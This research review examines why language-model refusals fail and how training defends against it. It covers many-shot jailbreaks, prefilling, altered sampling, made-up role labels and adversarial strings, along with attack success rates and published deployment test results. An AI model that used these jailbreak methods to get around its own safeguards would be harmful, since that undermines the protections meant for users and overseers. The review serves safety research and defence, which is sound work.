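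Averaging over requests might reconcile the exponential and power-law results. If the evidence per demonstration, Δ, varies between requests, the model can approach certainty exponentially on each request while the average follows a power law. Over n demonstrations, the average of e^(−nΔ) falls as n^(−α) if the density of requests near Δ = 0 is proportional to Δ^(α−1). Schaeffer and colleagues used the same mathematics to explain power laws in repeated sampling. Fitting a separate curve to each request would test whether the explanation also holds for demonstrations.

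Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, asked whether the power law is needed at all. They derived the probability of the next example from Bayes' rule:

P(next example) = (ρ₊ p₊^(κn+1) + ρ₋ p₋^(κn+1)) / (ρ₊ p₊^(κn) + ρ₋ p₋^(κn))

Here ρ₊ is the starting weight of the task in the prompt, and p₊ is the probability of an example under that task. ρ₋ and p₋ are the same quantities for the alternatives. Because of the learned number κ, one demonstration can count as more or less than one update. With few demonstrations, the result is an average dominated by the task with the larger starting weight, and it approaches p₊ as the number of demonstrations grows.

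The researchers compared this law with three others, first on small models they trained on artificial text and then on seven Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. The table shows the prediction error as a fraction of the average measured probability.

| Law | Artificial text, all points | Artificial text, predicted from the first 5% | Seven real models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
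| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic curve | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bayesian law | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |

The Bayesian law was best at predicting results on long prompts from results on short ones when the models were trained on artificial text. On the real models, most differences between the laws were not statistically significant, so Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

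Their error measure also hides part of the disagreement. It uses ordinary probabilities, so changes in the probability of very rare answers barely affect it, though they do show up in the logarithms that Anil and colleagues use.

Arora and colleagues also fitted the law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning lowered the starting weight of harmful behaviour, but enough demonstrations still raised that behaviour's weight to nearly 100%. They conclude that such training changes how likely the model is to start in a harmful mode but does not change what it can do in that mode. However, in their small models, direct preference optimization also changed the probabilities within each task, and all four laws then fitted less well, so a change in λ does not fully describe every kind of training.

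### Letting the evidence shrink

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, keep the Bayesian sum but let each demonstration add less than the one before:

L = b + a·m + γ N^(1−α)

N is the number of demonstrations, b is the starting log-odds, and γ and α determine how evidence accumulates. The term a·m represents activation steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction to the network's activations with strength m. Steering shifts the log-odds by a constant, as a change in λ would.

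Safety training is more valuable when each new demonstration adds less evidence than the last. With starting log-odds of −13.8, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, it takes 191 demonstrations to reach even odds, compared with 14 in the simple mixture. Making λ a thousand times smaller raises the 191 to about 430, but adds only seven demonstrations in the simple mixture.

The researchers tested the equation on yes-or-no questions about five character traits, including psychopathy and narcissism, with up to 128 demonstrations. They fitted it at some steering strengths and predicted the results at others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98. The equation also predicts the number of demonstrations at which the trait becomes the likelier answer:

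N\* = (−(b + a·m) / γ)^(1/(1−α))

These predictions correlated with the measured crossover points at 0.97 for Llama and Gemma-2-9B, and at 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B. The pattern did not hold under very strong steering, which pushed the answers towards chance. The tests used averages over many prompts, so the equation may describe a single request less well.

Bigelow and colleagues assume the power law, so their equation's success does not explain it. They take the negative log-probability of the n-th example to be A/n^α, apart from a constant, and sum this over N examples to get a total proportional to N^(1−α). They then put the total into the Bayesian formula, which gives a probability that approaches certainty faster than any power law. The result therefore conflicts with the assumption at large N. This may matter little below 128 demonstrations, but it makes the equation risky to apply to much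 longer prompts.

### The answer's own opening as evidence

Shallow alignment alone does not explain the effect of demonstrations, but the mixture can connect the two. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, analyse models with several modes whose texts are alike up to some point and then diverge within a few tokens. They call those few tokens a critical window. In their jailbreak example, the window falls at the start of the answer, because the safe mode nearly always begins with a refusal.

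The tokens of the answer also count as evidence. Suppose a compliant opening has a probability of 50% in the harmful mode and one in a million in the safe mode. Prefilling it adds 13.1 nats of evidence for the harmful mode, as much as 13 demonstrations add in the earlier example. Like demonstrations, prefilling raises the harmful mode's weight, but it does so after the answer has begun rather than before.

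Li and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain why training on corrections helps. If the safe mode includes answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, a harmful opening no longer identifies the harmful mode. They also show that the number of examples needed to identify a mode does not grow with the length of the context, which agrees with Wei and colleagues' bound.

As a practical test, they built detectors from such likelihood ratios. For five types of jailbreak, the share of attacks detected was five to ten times the false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts would therefore catch only 5% to 10% of attacks, so the ratio contains some information about harm but far too little for a filter.

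### Demonstrations as fine-tuning

Chen and colleagues, whose defence adds one refusal at the end of the prompt, propose that harmful demonstrations act like a temporary round of harmful fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning on N examples changes the weights θ by a sum of gradients:

θ_harm = θ − c (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on example i, and c is the step size. For demonstrations, the weights stay fixed and the activations Z at the real request change instead. Chen and colleagues write the changed activations as those of a model whose weights had moved by an average of the gradients:

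Z\* = Z(θ − (η/N)(g₁ + … + g_N)) ≈ Z(θ) − (η/N) ∇Z · (g₁ + … + g_N)

η is another step size, and ∇Z describes how the activations respond to a small change in the weights. The second expression is a first-order approximation, which is accurate only for small changes. It ignores the way one update alters the effect of the next, and a change large enough to turn a refusal into an answer may not be small.

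The formula for demonstrations also does not explain why activations drifted further as Chen and colleagues went from one demonstration to 16, because it averages the gradients. If every demonstration has the same gradient g, the average of 16 is still g, so the shift is the same as with one. Fine-tuning on those 16 would move the weights 16 times as far as fine-tuning on one. Averaging varied demonstrations could cancel out what is specific to each topic and leave a clearer push towards compliance, but that benefit would level off. For the shift to keep growing steadily, η would have to rise with N.

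The link to real networks is also incomplete. The formula defines Z\* as the result of a gradient step, so the approximation follows whether or not a network computes such a step. To support the claim that networks do this, Chen and colleagues rely on earlier work, including proofs that simplified attention can carry out steps similar to gradient descent. They also use a result in which each token of context acts like a small change to the weights of the network's later units. Those changes accumulate, but the equation for them does not contain the gradient of a harmful fine-tuning loss.

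In their explanation of the defence, the safe demonstration and the harmful ones both shift activations at the position of the real request, and the two shifts add together. But the safe demonstration comes after the request, so it can change activations only at later positions, including the one that produces the first token of the answer. The defence may work well because of this placement, in which case its success is weak evidence for the fine-tuning account.

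### What a long enough prompt can do

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) makes the broadest claim. It proves that if safety training leaves an undesired behaviour with any probability above zero, some prompt can bring it back, and that the behaviour's probability increases with the length of the prompt.

The proof scores each sentence from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good, and treats the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part with weight λ and a well-behaved part. It assumes that the bad part's average score is at most some negative number γ. It also assumes that sentences drawn from the bad part are more probable under that part than under the good part, with an average log-ratio above some positive number β, however many sentences have come before. Then for any ε above zero, some prompt brings the model's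 average score below γ + ε.

The proof uses the same accumulation of evidence as the two-mode model. Each sentence of bad behaviour adds at least β nats of evidence on average, so a long enough run outweighs any λ above zero. Even if λ were 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the starting log-odds would be only about −230.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to three other situations. A safety prompt gives only finite protection if the log-ratio of the two parts does not vary too much between sentences. A user can reach the same outcome over several turns when the prompt length at each turn is limited. Choosing the best-behaved of several sampled answers does not guarantee safety either.

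The theorem is less general than the phrase "any probability above zero" suggests. Every model meets that condition, because the softmax function never outputs zero. The condition on β is harder to meet, because it requires part of the model to stay recognizably bad throughout the prompt. If a model tended to return to refusing regardless of what the assistant had said earlier, past compliance would be weak evidence about the next answer, and the theorem would not apply.

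The argument still works if each sentence adds less evidence as the prompt gets longer, as long as the total grows without limit. Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) note in the conference version of the paper, *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, that β can be replaced by a quantity that decays to zero as a power law. If the n-th sentence adds 1/√n nats, the total eventually exceeds any starting deficit. If it adds 1/n², the total stays below 1.65 nats, so log-odds that start at −13.8 would stay negative at any prompt length.

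Real prompts also have a maximum length, and the theorem does not guarantee that an effective prompt will fit. It also does not cover a service that blocks suspicious prompts before they reach the model. Within those limits, the number of sentences needed for even odds depends on the ratio of the starting deficit to the evidence per sentence. Wolf and colleagues found preliminary signs in Meta's LLaMA models that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes undesired behaviour more distinguishable, which raises β. Suppose training lowers λ from one in a thousand to one in a million but doubles β from 0.5 to 1 nat. The number of sentences needed is about 14 both before and after, so the training adds no protection against this kind of attack.

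GPT-OSS-20B resisted 128 demonstrations, which suggests that the evidence from each one can instead be very small. If each harmful demonstration had added one nat of evidence, six would have raised the model's compliance rate from 10.3% to about 98%.

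## Experiments that change the safety training

If GPT-OSS-20B resists attacks because of its training, other developers should be able to train models that resist them too. Researchers have tested this by changing a model's safety training and measuring which attacks still work. The results are also evidence about why refusals fail. If safety training lowers only the starting odds of a harmful answer, an attack that uses demonstrations should need more of them but still work. If safety training fails because it is shallow, extending it to later tokens should make prefilling and unusual sampling less effective.

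New training can make a model less useful or more likely to refuse harmless requests, so experiments need to measure both. The hardest test is an adaptive attack, one designed or optimized against the newly trained model.

### Training on short attacks

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training made harmful answers less likely when a prompt had no demonstrations, but left the exponent of the power law almost unchanged. They then trained models on examples of the attack. In supervised training, they paired prompts containing up to ten harmful demonstrations with harmless answers, and tested the model on prompts with up to 30. This training also made harmful answers less likely without any demonstrations in the prompt, but each added demonstration still helped the attack about as much as before.

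Reinforcement learning gave the same result. The researchers took a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet been through this stage of training, so the attack still worked on it. They replaced the usual harmlessness prompts with attacks of up to ten demonstrations, and a preference model penalized harmful answers. The exponent did not fall even when attacks made up half of the training prompts. Reinforcement learning can also sharpen a model's probabilities as a lower temperature would, which might make harmful answers look rarer than they are. The researchers found that this was not the main cause of the improvement.

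After enough supervised training, adding harmless examples to the prompt no longer made a harmless answer more likely, presumably because the model already gave such answers without them. Harmful examples still made a harmful answer more likely. This fits the view that safety training changes the initial odds of a harmful answer but not how much each harmful demonstration raises them.

Such training could still protect a model with a short context window, because a modest rise in the intercept greatly increases the number of demonstrations an attacker needs. But on Claude 2.0, combining demonstrations with a second kind of attack made harmful answers more likely at every prompt length tested, which would offset some of that increase. The main results for the specially trained models do not include adaptive attacks or a measure of usefulness.

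### Longer attacks and made-up labels

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) reported in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* that training can change the exponent after all. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 further examples. Some were attacks containing 8 to 49 harmful demonstrations, or 8 to 65 in which the assistant insulted the user, and each attack ended with a refusal or a polite answer.

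Half of these attacks used the model's own role markers. The other half put the invented dialogue inside the user's message with made-up speaker labels, as an attacker would have to do if the provider stripped out role markers. The training set also contained ordinary conversations, along with number puzzles that a model can solve only by learning from examples in the prompt.

The table shows how the logarithm of the harmful answer's negative log-likelihood changed as researchers added up to 48 demonstrations. A negative slope means harmful answers became more likely. The training examples came from the same sources as the insults and the first set of harmful requests, but not the other two sets.

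| Test | Original model, made-up labels | Trained model, made-up labels | Trained model, role markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | −0.022 | −0.013 | −0.011 |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | −0.003 | +0.003 | +0.010 |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | −0.007 | +0.001 | +0.002 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.005 | +0.001 |

Training flattened the slope in all four tests and removed the downward trend in three. It also improved the answers. With 48 demonstrations and standard role markers, GPT-4 Turbo rated 54% of the original model's answers to set 1 appropriate, compared with 98% of the trained model's. On the insults test, the share rose from 3% to 97% after training.

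Made-up labels alone raised the original model's rate on set 1 to 99%. But unfamiliar labels had made the attack stronger on Claude 2.0. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that the small Llama model could not follow a dialogue with strange labels, so part of the apparent protection may disappear in a more capable model.

They attribute the change in exponent to the made-up labels in their training data, but length could also explain it. Anil and colleagues trained on up to ten demonstrations and tested on 30, whereas the Llama tests stayed within the lengths covered in training, so the slope might steepen again at longer lengths. The researchers project that attacks from set 1 would begin to work at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens, which they describe as four times the model's context window. But Kim and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so someone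 could test the projection directly.

After the training, the model did as well as before on a task that requires learning from up to 64 examples. Its score on a conversation benchmark fell from 7.85 to 7.73, a difference that was not statistically significant. It also refused fewer harmless requests. But in ordinary conversations, GPT-4 Turbo rated the original model's answer better 53% of the time and the trained model's answer better 18% of the time. The trained model explained less and used fewer lists. The researchers think training on a larger set of ordinary conversations would fix this.

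These results reduce the worry that a developer cannot block harmful demonstrations without damaging in-context learning, although they come from one small model and a simple learning task. The model trains on dialogues in which an assistant complies many times and then refuses. On the two-mode account, past compliance then predicts the next answer less well, so each demonstration adds less evidence. The researchers tried only one adaptation of the attack, made-up labels, and training had already covered that kind of attack.

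In a side experiment, they also trained the model to predict the invented assistant's harmful answers, hoping it would learn to distinguish that character from itself. The slopes became even flatter. They left this method out of the final version because the model might also have been learning to behave badly.

### What supervised and preference training contribute

Developers rarely publish the intermediate versions of a model, but the developers of OLMo-3.1-32B did. Dai and Patel used them to find out when in training benign demonstrations stop affecting compliance with harmful requests. They repeated their test, which adds benign demonstrations to a fixed number of harmful ones. The table gives the coefficient β₂ and the resulting change in the odds of compliance when the number of benign demonstrations rises from 0 to 31.

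| Version of OLMo-3.1-32B | β₂ | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | +0.0919 | × 1.38 |
| After direct preference optimization | −0.0114 | × 0.96 |
| After reinforcement learning (final) | −0.0118 | × 0.96 |

After supervised fine-tuning, benign demonstrations (ordinary helpful exchanges) made the model more willing to answer harmful requests. After preference optimization, this effect (β₂) was no longer distinguishable from zero. The last stage, which rewards answers that a program can check, lowered compliance overall but did not change how the model responded to benign demonstrations.

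Dai and Patel suggest that supervised fine-tuning leaves refusal entangled with general cooperativeness, so a prompt that makes the model more cooperative also makes it refuse less. Preference optimization trains the model on a preferred and a rejected answer to the same request, which might teach it to treat refusal and cooperativeness separately. They acknowledge that it is an open question whether the two become separate inside the network. The preference stage also used new data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data.

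Harmful demonstrations still worked on the final model. Preference optimization therefore removed the evidence OLMo got from one kind of demonstration but not the other, and a single change in the starting odds cannot explain that difference. Dai and Patel compared existing models and tested only compliance, so their experiment did not measure any loss of usefulness. It also included no adaptive attacks.

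### Training a model to recover

If a model has never practised refusing after a harmful opening, as shallow alignment suggests, another remedy is to add that practice to its training. Qi and colleagues built 256 training examples, each containing a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time an example was drawn, the model was trained to refuse immediately. Otherwise, it was given the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with k chosen at random between 1 and 100, and trained to switch to the refusal from there, even mid-sentence.

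To preserve the model's other behaviour, the researchers added ordinary instructions x′ with the answers y′ that the original model gave to them. The training minimized

α × E[−log P(r | x, h₁, …, h_k)] + (1 − α) × E[−log P(y′ | x′)]

with α set to 0.2, so that safety examples had a fifth of the weight. The table gives attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after this training. The last two rows are for an attack that adds a computed string of tokens to the request.

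| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Changed decoding settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Changed decoding settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| Computed string, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Computed string, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

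The cost was small. The model's win rate on ordinary instructions, against an older OpenAI model, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

A few hundred examples nearly eliminated the weakness to prefilling, which is good evidence that it came from a gap in training. The decoding results are harder to interpret because half of the safety draws were plain refusals, which may have made refusal openings more probable, so that sampling missed them less often. Training on plain refusals alone would show how much of the improvement comes from learning to recover.

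A prefill of 40 tokens is also well within the 100 that training covered. Zhang and colleagues tested their marker defence with 500-token prefills. With prefills of that length, a version of Gemma-2-9B with the same kind of training refused only 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the benchmark. It refused 12.8% of harmless XSTest questions, compared with 14.0% for the ordinary version. Zhang's team concludes that such training merely moves the failure point deeper into the response. That seems too harsh if the Gemma model also trained on no more than 100 tokens, because it still refused about half of the requests when prefills were at least five times as long. Still, an attacker who can choose the length of the prefill will often succeed.

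Lyu and colleagues propose choosing training examples adversarially. Their method inserts harmful text at random points in a refusal, picks the insertion that the current model is most likely to continue, and trains the model to return to refusing. A first version made models more resistant to inserted text and remained competitive against prefilling. The method in effect runs an adaptive attack during training, but it covers only the kind of attack the trainer has thought of.

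### Protecting the first five tokens

Qi and colleagues' second method accepts that alignment is shallow and tries to keep it in place when a customer fine-tunes the model. It replaces the usual loss for the token at position t with

(2/βₜ) log(1 + exp(βₜ Δₜ)), where Δₜ = log P_aligned(yₜ) − log P(yₜ)

P_aligned is the probability under the original aligned model, and P is the probability under the model in training. The constant βₜ sets how strongly the loss resists change at that position. Its effect is to multiply the ordinary update for the token by

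wₜ = 2 / (1 + exp(−βₜ Δₜ))

At the start the two models are identical, so Δₜ is zero and wₜ is 1. Suppose fine-tuning then makes a token ten times as likely, which gives Δₜ = −2.3. For the second to fifth tokens, βₜ is 2, so wₜ falls to 0.02 and learning almost stops. For all later tokens, βₜ is 0.1, so wₜ falls only to 0.89. For the first token, βₜ is 0.5.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusal by accident. The table shows the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered harmfully after fine-tuning on each of three ordinary tasks, and its score on that task.

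| Task | Harmful, usual loss | Harmful, protected | Score, usual loss | Score, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing dialogues | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Writing database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

The only sizeable drop in performance was in mathematics, and Gemma-7B had no drop on the same task. The protection also worked fairly well against two other kinds of deliberately harmful fine-tuning. On Llama, these attacks succeeded 79.5% and 90.9% of the time with the usual loss function, and 8.1% and 10.9% of the time with the protected one.

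The method is evidence for shallow alignment, but its practical use is narrow. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can impose this loss, although a person with the weights can fine-tune with the usual loss instead. The method also does not prevent attacks that use in-context demonstrations or changes to decoding settings.

### More suppression at every position

Kumar and colleagues tried to deepen alignment with preference optimization, without writing recovery examples. They first had to filter the data, keeping only pairs with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. In one widely used dataset, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because the label meant only that an answer was the safer of the two. In another, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe.

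Their method, Staged-Competence, orders these pairs by difficulty. The untrained model answers each request, and a separate program measures how similar that answer is to the safe and the unsafe one:

m = similarity(model's answer, safe answer) − similarity(model's answer, unsafe answer)

A high m means the pair is easy. Training runs in three stages, from the easiest third of the pairs to the hardest. Within each stage, the pool of pairs grows quickly at first and then more slowly, so roughly half are available after a quarter of the stage.

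Preference optimization compares the model with a fixed reference copy and rewards it for favouring the safe answer more than the copy does. That reward levels off as the model moves away from the copy. Staged-Competence replaces the copy with the current model after each stage, so the model can again earn more reward by favouring the safe answer more strongly.

Staged-Competence raised the average suppression δ between positions 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer to 9.0, from 3.3 with standard preference optimization. If the logarithms are natural, training with Staged-Competence made a typical token there about 8,100 times less likely, compared with 27 times for the standard method. The table gives attack success rates for prefilling and for token strings that the researchers computed on another version of the model.

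| Model | Prefilling, standard | Prefilling, staged | Computed string, standard | Computed string, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 41.6% | 29.1% | 23.6% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 23.5% | 31.6% | 13.4% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 34.2% | 15.3% | 16.4% | 2.7% |

Deeper suppression came with better resistance, but prefilling still worked on 15% to 29% of requests. The measured tokens had become thousands of times less likely, but the model could word a harmful answer differently.

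The result also doesn't separate the effect of deeper training from that of stronger training in general, which would explain the lower success rates about as well. Suppression was about three times as large as with standard training when summed over the whole answer, and 2.7 times as large between positions 20 and 100. The method therefore increased suppression throughout the answer, including at the opening, and did not shift it towards later tokens.

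This study did include adaptive attacks. In one, a second language model repeatedly rewrote the prompt based on the target's answers. In another, a program used the target's probabilities to search for an effective string. The average success rate across all five attacks fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. None of the five relied on a series of harmful demonstrations, so the experiment did not test whether deeper suppression helps against such demonstrations.

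Scores on two general benchmarks changed by at most about three percentage points, and refusals of harmless XSTest questions stayed at or near zero. The researchers trained small sets of added weights instead of the whole network. When they applied the method to the original models, with their built-in refusals intact, the models' safety stayed the same or improved slightly.

### Deciding before reasoning

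A reasoning model can write hundreds or thousands of tokens of thinking between the request and any refusal. Chen and colleagues noticed that several DeepSeek models refused far more reliably with this thinking switched off, so they developed PreSafe to make the safety decision before the first token of reasoning.

PreSafe begins with a safer model, which can be the same model with its thinking switched off. The researchers record which requests it refuses and train a small classifier to predict those decisions. The classifier then assigns a refusal probability p′ to each request in a larger set. During training, a temporary output unit reads the reasoning model's activations for the request, averaged over its tokens, and produces its own estimate p. The training minimizes

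L = L_task + λ L_align

L_align measures the disagreement between p and p′, and λ sets its weight. L_task is the ordinary supervised loss, which trains the model to refuse harmful requests at once and to reason about harmless ones. The researchers discard the temporary unit after training, so the finished model runs as before.

Six models with 4 to 14 billion weights were trained on about 5,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless requests. The share of StrongREJECT requests that the models did not refuse fell from 26.0–67.0% to 2.9–7.1%. On the harder WildJailbreak prompts, it fell from 51.2–64.4% to 14.0–24.8%.

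A further test on one of the DeepSeek models separated the two parts of the loss.

| Training | Not refused, StrongREJECT | Not refused, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 64.4% |
| L_task only | 11.2% | 53.6% |
| L_task and L_align | 5.4% | 18.8% |

Teaching the model to refuse before it reasons was enough for most plainly worded requests but helped much less with disguised ones. For disguised requests, about three quarters of the improvement came from training the activations. This supports the finding from interpretability experiments that information at the end of the prompt largely determines whether a model refuses. Copying the safer model's token probabilities helped only to a limited extent.

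The training's side effects varied by model. On 500 harmless instructions, the smallest DeepSeek model's refusal rate rose from 4.0% to 11.4%, and the Skywork model's rose from 9.0% to 13.8%. The two Qwen3 models refused slightly fewer than before. The two models tested on reasoning scored about the same as before.

These tests used attack prompts from existing collections, not prompts optimized against the trained models. Some of the prompts may also have resembled the training requests, which GPT-5 generated in many adversarial styles. An attacker who adapts to PreSafe would probably succeed more often than the attacks in these tests did.

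An early decision may also be easy to overwrite, because a person who can prefill the model's output can write the decision too. *ShallowDefend* trains a model to write an assessment and a decision before its answer. When *ShallowDefend* replaced the model's decision with the opposite one, the answer became more or less safe to match. The decision did not fully control the answer, because training had also made the answer itself more resistant.

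## What developers and outside testers report about deployed systems

A user can replace the refusal at the start of a model's answer only if the service lets them write part of that answer. Several of the newest commercial models no longer allow this, and some also reject changes to the temperature. Providers can also add their own system prompts and run separate software that blocks requests.

### What the APIs accept in late 2026

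In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling part of an answer to skip introductions, enforce formats such as JSON and keep a character consistent in role play. Most outside users have not been able to do this since Claude Opus 4.6. If a developer tries it with Claude Fable 5.2, launched in November 2026, the API returns an error. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to put instructions in the system prompt instead, and to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k.

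According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), prefilling and changed sampling settings can also cause errors on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for high-volume work. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 still accepts changed sampling settings.

OpenAI's reasoning models also restrict sampling settings. In 2025, Microsoft, which hosts these models, listed temperature and top-p among the settings they don't support. In the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported, with the error message, that the model accepted only the default temperature of 1. GPT-5.4 accepts temperature and top-p, but only with reasoning switched off.

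Other services let developers choose sampling settings. An example in Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* sets the temperature of Gemini 2.5 Flash to zero. OpenRouter, which passes requests to models from many companies, also accepts sampling settings, and its *Parameters* documentation gives a default temperature of 1.0.

Anthropic's migration guide lists what developers should change about prefilling and sampling but gives no reasons, so the changes may have nothing to do with refusals. Another possible reason is watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical mark to generated text. Anthropic warns that text from Sonnet 4.6 may lack the watermark if the developer has changed the sampling settings.

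Developers also no longer write role markers themselves. In Anthropic's older interface, they typed the speaker labels into one long block of text. Anthropic replaced it with an interface that takes a list of messages and a separate system prompt, and removed the old one from its Python library in August 2026.

Developers can still supply complete earlier assistant messages, which is how most experiments present harmful demonstrations. Fable 5.2 returns its reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the developer sends back with the next request. If anything before a block has changed, the API rejects the request or, if the developer prefers, drops the block. This check prevents reasoning from being reused in an altered conversation, but it does not show that the model wrote the visible messages.

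The experiments on prefilling and high temperatures therefore have little direct relevance to someone using Fable 5.2, but those on demonstrations still matter. The experiments on repeated sampling also matter, because refusals failed on some tries even at a temperature of 1.

### The same weights with a system prompt

Anthropic tests its models both with and without the system prompt from its chat website, claude.ai. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives results for requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. The table shows the share of harmful requests where the model's answer helped with the harm, and the share of harmless requests it refused. Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production.

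| Model | Harmful answers: API, no system prompt | Harmful answers: claude.ai | Refused harmless: API, no system prompt | Refused harmless: claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

Of the four models, Fable 5.1 gave the largest number of harmful answers without a system prompt and almost the smallest with one. A safety prompt can therefore still change a 2026 model's behaviour a great deal and reverse the ranking of two models. The prompt also reduced helpfulness less than the prompts in the 2024 experiments on Llama-2-Chat did. Refusals of harmless requests rose by less than one percentage point in all four models.

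The 5.33% probably overstates how much serious help Fable 5.1 gave, because Anthropic graded the answers conservatively. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came from requests about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to decline the explicit request but add related practical detail, often while discouraging drug use. In one case it refused to name a dose but explained how to make an injection safer. A judge that looked only for refusal phrases would have counted these answers as refusals. Llama 2, by contrast, almost always gave a safe answer when it opened with an explicit refusal.

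The system prompt made a larger difference in longer conversations. Another Claude model played a user, following a script written by policy experts, and a judge assessed the whole conversation. Fable 5.1 responded appropriately from start to finish in 60% of conversations about suicide and self-harm on the API and 94% on claude.ai. This 34-point gap is well outside the 14-point margin of error for the API figure. For child safety, the rate was 84% on the API and 100% on claude.ai.

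Anthropic's reviewers also noticed that the model sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. The system prompt reduced this problem but did not remove it.

### Harmful turns in the model's voice

The published test closest to the experiments on harmful demonstrations is part of Anthropic's automated audit. In about 4,100 sessions per model, an investigator model probes the model under test, and a judge model scores the tested model's behaviour. In some sessions, the investigator inserts complete harmful messages as if the tested model had written them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, was slightly more susceptible to this than Opus 5 but less susceptible than Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5.

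That result ranks the models but doesn't show how many demonstrations it takes for refusals to fail. The published score is a single average per model, so it can't show whether susceptibility keeps rising as the harmful messages accumulate. In some sessions, the investigator also wrote the model's private reasoning, which customers cannot do, so the scores may overstate the risk from ordinary API users.

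Models that become better at resisting direct misuse do not always become better at resisting fabricated conversation history. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was harder to misuse than Sonnet 4.6 but slightly more susceptible to prefilling and harmful system prompts. Tests that used only plain harmful requests would not have detected this increased susceptibility.

Unfamiliar formats also remain a problem. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 wrote mustard gas instructions in an Excel spreadsheet* describes pilot tests in which the model operated a computer through its graphical interface. The tests found misuse that was rare or absent in text conversations. Anthropic concluded that its standard alignment training was probably less effective in graphical interfaces. Researchers suspected the same kind of failure when unfamiliar speaker labels weakened refusals in Claude 2.0, but here an ordinary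 product feature changes the format.

### Two hundred attempts

Some of the clearest numbers on repeated attempts against a commercial model concern prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. The model's task is to ignore those instructions, which is related to refusal but not the same. VentureBeat compared results from the Opus 4.6 system card.

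When the model operated a graphical interface with its reasoning switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards.

If every attempt had the same independent 17.8% chance of success, about 24 attempts would give a 99% chance of at least one success. The measured rate was still well below 99% after 200 attempts, so some test cases were probably much harder than others. Harmful requests show the same pattern under repeated sampling. The safeguards reduced the final rate by about a quarter, which is useful but far from complete protection against someone who can keep trying.

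A hosted provider can limit a user's attempts by restricting or banning the user. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced profiles that let a company reselling access identify which customer sent each request. Anthropic can then act against one customer without cutting off the whole company. Calculations that assume unlimited independent attempts therefore overstate the risk from a user whom the provider detects early. They fit downloaded models better, because no provider monitors the attempts.

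### Classifiers around the model

Some providers also run safety classifiers, separate programs that check a conversation for particular kinds of harm. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists one for cybersecurity and one for biology. When a classifier blocks a request, the API returns a refusal that includes the policy area. The developer can have another model answer instead.

The block can come before the model writes anything or partway through its answer. A check on later text could in principle make up for shallow alignment, because it can stop an answer that began without a refusal, however the software sampled the first token. But it covers only the kinds of harm the provider built it to detect, so safety in most of the 16 policy areas in Anthropic's tests still depends largely on the model and its instructions.

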